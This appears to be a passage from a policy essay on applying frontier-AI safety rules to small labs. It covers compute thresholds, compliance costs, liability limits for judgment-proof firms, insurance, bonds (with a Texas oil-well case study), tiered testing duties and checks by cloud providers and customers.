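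The simplest remedy is to update the threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. To keep covering the same capability as the compute needed for it falls sixfold a year, California would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. A training run of that size would then cost roughly $240,000, and the law would apply to university groups. To keep covering only the leading labs, whose training compute grows fivefold a year, California would have to raise the threshold to about 1.3 × 10^28 over the same period.

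SB 53's thresholds will probably rise, because from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year how to keep the law's definitions focused on models "at the frontier" and on "well-resourced" developers. Only the legislature can change those definitions. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and the Act calls for it to take better algorithms and hardware into account.

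Measuring capability, as the first version of SB 1047 tried to do, would track the danger more directly. According to SB 53, a good definition should be simple, let developers tell before training whether it applies to them, and let outsiders verify the result. A capability test makes it hard to tell before training, because developers don't know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it. It also rewards careless testing, since a lab that doesn't try hard to bring out a model's abilities gets a low score and stays exempt.

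A regulator could reduce these problems by testing in two steps. Every lab above a low compute threshold, say 10^24, would run a standard set of public tests, and only models that scored well would need the full programme. The public tests would cost about $20,000 by the earlier estimate, which even Arcee could easily afford. An outside tester could repeat them on a sample of models to catch labs that hadn't tried to get their models' best scores.

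In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Many dangers depend on how a company behaves rather than on the properties of one model. A company may guard its weights badly, use unreleased models carelessly internally or ignore its own staff's warnings. A company-wide rule also removes the incentive to keep each training run just under a limit.

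This approach works well for regulating large labs, and it would have kept a lab with high spending and no revenue subject to the RAISE Act's full duties. But it deliberately leaves out small labs. A lab that spent just under $1 billion and put 12 percent of it into one training run, roughly MiniMax's share, could match a leading lab's $1 billion run about a year later. Regulating the company works best if the main danger comes from the newest capabilities. If older capabilities stay dangerous as they spread to more labs, a law also needs a test based on capability.

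### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate is that American safety laws would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, guessed that the evaluators METR and Apollo Research had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He raised the total to $25 million because a large lab pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent. Alexander guessed another 1 percent for possible later rules on outside audits and on tracking where chips are.

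This is a rough estimate, and the step from 0.1 to 1 percent rests on the opinions of people he doesn't name. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed training cost. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training all its models in 2025, and $25 million would be 0.6 percent of that. For Arcee's $20 million model, the same tests would cost more than the training.

Another way to estimate the cost is to count the staff that SB 53 requires. The headcounts here are assumptions, and each person costs $350,000 a year, as before. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold might need a tenth of one person's time for its reports and notices, or $35,000 a year. A large one might need five people to maintain the framework, write the summaries and handle staff complaints, for $1.75 million, plus $1.65 million to test one major model. The total, $3.4 million, is 0.7 percent of revenue for a lab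 that has just passed $500 million, but it would be 14 percent of a 30-person lab's budget.

These figures support the objection that fixed duties favour large firms, but only for laws that give every firm the same duties. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small labs from most of the safety duties and nearly all of the burden. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required yearly impact assessments from organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as schools and hospitals. Alexander argues that such rules burden small organisations far more than a fixed cost on each training run burdens a giant lab.

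The objection applies more strongly to the European rules, because a small lab that crosses 10^25 operations gets no exemption for its size. It could train a slightly smaller model, not offer the model in Europe, or build on a larger lab's model. Building on a larger lab's model would make it more dependent on the large firms.

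## Holding smaller labs to safety duties

Victims can sue a lab even if it falls below every legal threshold. If a lab had to pay for all the harm it caused, the threat of a lawsuit might make it careful without any safety law. But a small lab can't pay more than it owns, so the threat may be too weak when the possible harm exceeds its assets.

### What a small lab stands to lose

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. A lab that has $10 million in assets and could cause $1 billion of harm therefore plans as though the harm were $10 million.

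Let x be the lab's yearly spending on precautions, p(x) the chance of a disaster, h the harm and y the lab's assets. The best choice for society is the x that minimises

x + p(x) · h

but a lab with y below h minimises x + p(x) · y. Suppose that the yearly chance of disaster is 5% × e^(−x/$2 million). Spending the first $1 million then lowers the chance from 5 to 3 percent. This prevents $19.7 million of expected harm, but saves the lab itself only $197,000, so it keeps the million. The table shows what labs with different assets would choose.

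| Lab's assets | Yearly spending on precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 5% |
| $40 million | $0 | 5% |
| $100 million | $1.8 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5.1 million | 0.4% |
| $1 billion | $6.4 million | 0.2% |

The small lab is also too willing to train the model. Even the best precautions, together with the expected harm that remains, cost $8.4 million a year, so the model is worth training only if its benefits exceed that. The lab with $10 million expects to lose only $500,000, so it will train the model for any gain above that amount.

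The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a lab pays only if it took less than proper care. In this example, labs would take full precautions once they had about $370 million, instead of $1 billion. The lab with $10 million would still have too little at stake to do so, and courts would have to decide what proper care means for an AI lab before they could apply the rule.

These figures are for a lab that cares only about money. A founder may also fear hurting people or going to prison, even if the lab owns little.

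Shavell suggests making related parties liable too if they have money and can control the company. If an investment fund with $500 million were liable for the small lab's disasters, it would want the lab to spend about $5 million a year on precautions. But the fund might instead stop investing in small labs and buy shares in a large one. The main objection to most duties on small labs is that they could drive the labs out of the market in this way and leave AI in the hands of a few companies. The usual answer is that a lab that can't afford basic precautions shouldn't train a dangerous model.

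### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance makes a lab pay for the risk in advance. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover is p(x) × $1 billion. In the example above, that is $50 million for a lab that takes no precautions, $18 million for one that spends $2 million on them, and $2 million for one that spends $6.4 million. The lab would choose the last option because the combined cost of precautions and insurance is lowest, at $8.4 million. If it couldn't earn that much, it wouldn't train the model, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide which labs should exist.

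Compulsory insurance encourages a lab to be careful only if the insurer can check its precautions. Otherwise, the premium is the same whatever the lab does, so a fully insured lab has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can then lead to less care than no insurance. The requirement would also amount to a ban for a lab with $10 million, because the fair premium would be $50 million.

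Some safety work would be easier for insurers to check than the rest. They could give a discount to labs that limit access to the weights or let outside testers run an agreed set of tests. They would find it harder to reward a lab whose engineers take odd results seriously.

Few small labs would buy full cover voluntarily. For the lab with $10 million, 99 percent of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear.

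A bond is money, or a guarantee from a financial company, that a regulator can claim if a firm doesn't meet its obligations. It suits modest, foreseeable costs, such as cleaning up a site. A billion-dollar bond would exclude almost every lab, including careful ones that could easily pay for the $2 million of harm they are expected to cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both requirements can shut out firms that should be allowed to operate.

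### Oil and gas producers in Texas

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers, many of them small firms, to show through bonds that they could pay to clean up their wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to measure the law's effects.

Firms became subject to the rule when they renewed their yearly licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet. The exit rates come from the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, which counts years from March to February.

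| Share of firms leaving the industry | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second-smallest fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Exits fell below their usual level the year after, so some of these firms would probably have left soon anyway. Among the smallest 80 percent of firms, a producer's output fell by about 5 percent when it had to get a bond. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

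Environmental outcomes improved after the law. Firms leaving the industry had together been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month, and this fell to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent. The blowout figure compares Texas before and after the law, so other changes may have contributed. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51 percent.

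*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that bond sellers based their prices on a producer's finances and safety record. Violations fell among small producers, partly because the small firms with the worst records left the market, but hardly changed among large ones.

The rule concentrated the industry, but mainly by removing firms that did a lot of damage and produced little. The smallest fifth had revenues below $27,000 a year and were no threat to the large producers. A 30-person AI lab with a good model might be a serious competitor, so losing it could reduce competition more.

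Careful small firms also had trouble. Texas let producers with clean records pay $1,000 a year instead if they couldn't find a bond at a reasonable price. In the House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), supporters of looser rules complained that bureaucracy had kept all but a handful from using this option. Opponents replied that such payments wouldn't cover a quarter of the cost of plugging one well.

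The bonds were small. A producer could cover up to ten wells with $25,000 in bonds, while plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, according to the Ford School's *Large profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*. Producers can also transfer their wells to other firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with low revenue are especially likely to go to firms with low revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A large AI lab could similarly hand an old, risky model to a company with no assets, unless the law kept the original lab liable.

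### AI insurance in 2026

A company selling bonds in Texas could look up a driller's violations, but AI insurers have much less information to work with, and many are trying to limit their exposure. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). However, Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* reports that American insurers don't often use these exclusions.

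Specialist insurers sell AI policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Suppose the lab with $10 million had to buy the largest of these policies from an insurer that could check the lab's precautions. Together, the lab and its insurer would have $60 million at stake. The formula above implies that the lab would then spend about $800,000 a year on precautions. This would reduce the chance of disaster from 5 to 3.3 percent, compared with 0.2 percent under full cover.

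Even the largest labs can't buy full cover. CSIS reports that OpenAI has up to about $300 million in cover. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe and that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover one. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers could cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages, almost 70 times OpenAI's reported cover.

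CSIS gives two main reasons for the shortage. Insurers can't see how their customers use AI, and a flaw in one popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Rules that drove out small labs would make the second problem worse, because more companies would depend on the same few models.

Catastrophes are also too rare for insurers to set premiums from experience. Suppose 20 labs run dangerous models for five years without a disaster. The true risk could still be as high as 3 percent per lab per year (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range), so a fair annual premium for $1 billion of cover could be anything up to $30 million. Showing that the risk was below 0.2 percent would take about 1,500 lab-years without a disaster, or 75 years for 20 labs, and the models would have changed completely long before then.

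Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends rules like those for nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would be liable whether or not they had been careless, but only up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. The scheme would also cover events that could easily have become catastrophes, which are more common than actual catastrophes and would give insurers something to learn from. Small AI labs, though, are harder to find than the reactors covered by the American nuclear law. CSIS points out that there are about a hundred of those reactors, at known sites and all under one regulator.

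In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government provide compulsory insurance for harms too large for any insurer to cover. The government would set each developer's fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research. A small lab with a weak model would presumably pay little. The government could set fees this way despite the missing data, but they would be only as accurate as the experts' guesses.

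### Duties that rise with the danger

A fine has the same weakness as a lawsuit, because a lab with $10 million can't pay $15 million. Duties that a lab must meet before it releases a model don't depend on what it owns. Shavell notes that such rules work only as well as the regulator can design them, and that a company following them still doesn't pay for the harm it causes.

One set of rules for every lab would be too strict for weak models or too lax for strong ones. The two-step testing suggested earlier, which starts at 10^24 operations, could instead decide which duties apply. Every lab above that threshold would have four basic ones:

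1. Name one person who can delay a release and take the matter to the board. This needs no extra staff.
2. Run a standard set of public tests at three points in training, eight times each, and read the transcripts. This takes one tester and about $20,000 of computing, or $370,000.
3. Limit access to the weights and employ one security specialist, for $350,000.
4. File the results before release and report serious incidents afterwards. This takes a tenth of one person's time, or $35,000.

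The total is about $755,000 a year, or 3 percent of the $25 million budget for the 30-person lab costed earlier. The table adds two more steps, using the same unit costs.

| What triggers the duties | Duties | Yearly cost | Share of the 30-person lab's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | The four above | $0.76 million | 3% |
| Public tests can't rule out a serious danger | Also harder tests, an uplift trial, outside testers and level 2 security | $2.8 million | 11% |
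| The harder tests confirm the danger | The full programme, with level 3 security | $14.0 million | 56% |

The concentration objection is weak at the first step, because few labs would close because of a cost equal to 3 percent of their budget. It deserves more attention at the second step, where a lab might pay an extra $2 million only to learn that its model was harmless, while a rival with billions could easily afford the same bill.

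The answer to the objection is strongest at the third step, where most small labs would have to give up the model. The danger to outsiders is the same whether the lab is rich or poor. The lab could still stay in business by selling a weaker model or by retraining from scratch without the dangerous material. It couldn't leave the strong model on its servers without proper security, because even an unreleased model can be stolen.

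The jump from $2.8 million to $14 million gives labs a strong reason to deliberately do badly on the tests. An outside tester could repeat the public tests in about a week, at a cost of roughly $7,000 in wages and $20,000 in computing. To deter labs with little to lose, the law could also make it a crime for the named person to file false results.

A lab would learn its full costs only after paying for training. Testing partway through training would reduce the surprise, and the founder could then stop the run, find a richer partner or raise more money.

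### Cloud companies, hosting sites and customers

A small lab's suppliers and customers can help hold it to its safety duties, because they will know about the lab even though a regulator may never hear of it. Training with 10^24 operations at the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 takes about 850,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for five weeks. A cloud company would notice an order of that size and could ask for proof that the lab had registered with the regulator. Sites where labs publish weights, such as Hugging Face, could ask for test results before accepting a model, as could banks, hospitals and government departments before buying.

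Such checks can reach foreign companies. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to carry liability insurance, according to CSIS. When American and European sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it. Buyers of AI could similarly require insurance or a test report from labs in any country.

| Who checks | Where it fails for open-weight models | Where it fails for foreign labs |
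|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | People can run or retrain a copy on their own chips | The lab can train in a country without the rule |
| Hosting sites | Other sites can pass on copies after a removal | The lab can publish on a site at home |
| Large customers | Criminals don't need a contract to download a model | The lab may have enough customers elsewhere |
| Public buyers | Labs that give models away may not want public contracts | Only governments that apply the rule have any influence |

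Cloud checks also miss most further training because it needs too little computing. The work on Llama-SEA-LION would occupy 1,000 chips for only about three days, and removing a model's refusals can take far less. Hosting sites are better placed to catch a modified model. A check there can't stop a determined criminal, but it happens before the weights spread, the last point at which anyone can prevent a mistaken release.

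Customers probably have more influence over small labs than over large ones. CSIS reports that large companies accept contract terms from the leading labs that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few labs to choose from. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. A 30-person lab that needs its first big customer can't insist on its terms as firmly.

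Making intermediaries responsible could also concentrate the industry. If a cloud company were liable for what its customers train, its safest policy would be to refuse small labs. Some large cloud companies, such as Google, also build their own models, and a duty to inspect customers would let them see their rivals' plans. It would be safer for cloud companies to check for a registration number and leave the inspection to the regulator.

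### Free tests and public money

Governments could pay for some of this work. Repeating the public tests for 50 small labs would cost about $1.4 million a year. Giving ten of them free uplift trials and outside testing, at $670,000 per lab, would add $6.7 million. The total of $8.1 million is a little over half of the roughly $15 million a year America's testing centre now has. Free testing would help most at the second step, because a lab there doesn't yet know whether its model is dangerous and may be tempted to avoid finding out.

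Subsidised computing for safety work would help less, because most of a small lab's safety costs are wages. A lab that got free chips for tests and filters could also spend the savings on training a stronger model, in which case the subsidy would partly fund better performance. A government could limit this by running the tests on its own machines and giving the lab only the results.

Security is the largest cost and the most useful one to share. Suppose a government paid for a secure data centre where ten small labs could train and run their models, with one team of 24 guarding all of them. Each lab's equal share of the team's wages would be $840,000, instead of $8.4 million. Even if the labs paid those wages themselves, the full programme would cost each of them about $6.4 million, or 26 percent of a $25 million budget. The team would probably have to be larger than 24, because storing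 ten labs' weights in one place would attract more skilled thieves, and each lab would still have to watch its own employees.

Such help would weaken the case for telling poor labs to stay away from dangerous models, since what they can afford would depend partly on public spending. It would also encourage more labs to train such models, and each of those labs could make a mistake. Governments could offer the data centre only to labs that accept the full duties, and admit a few at a time.
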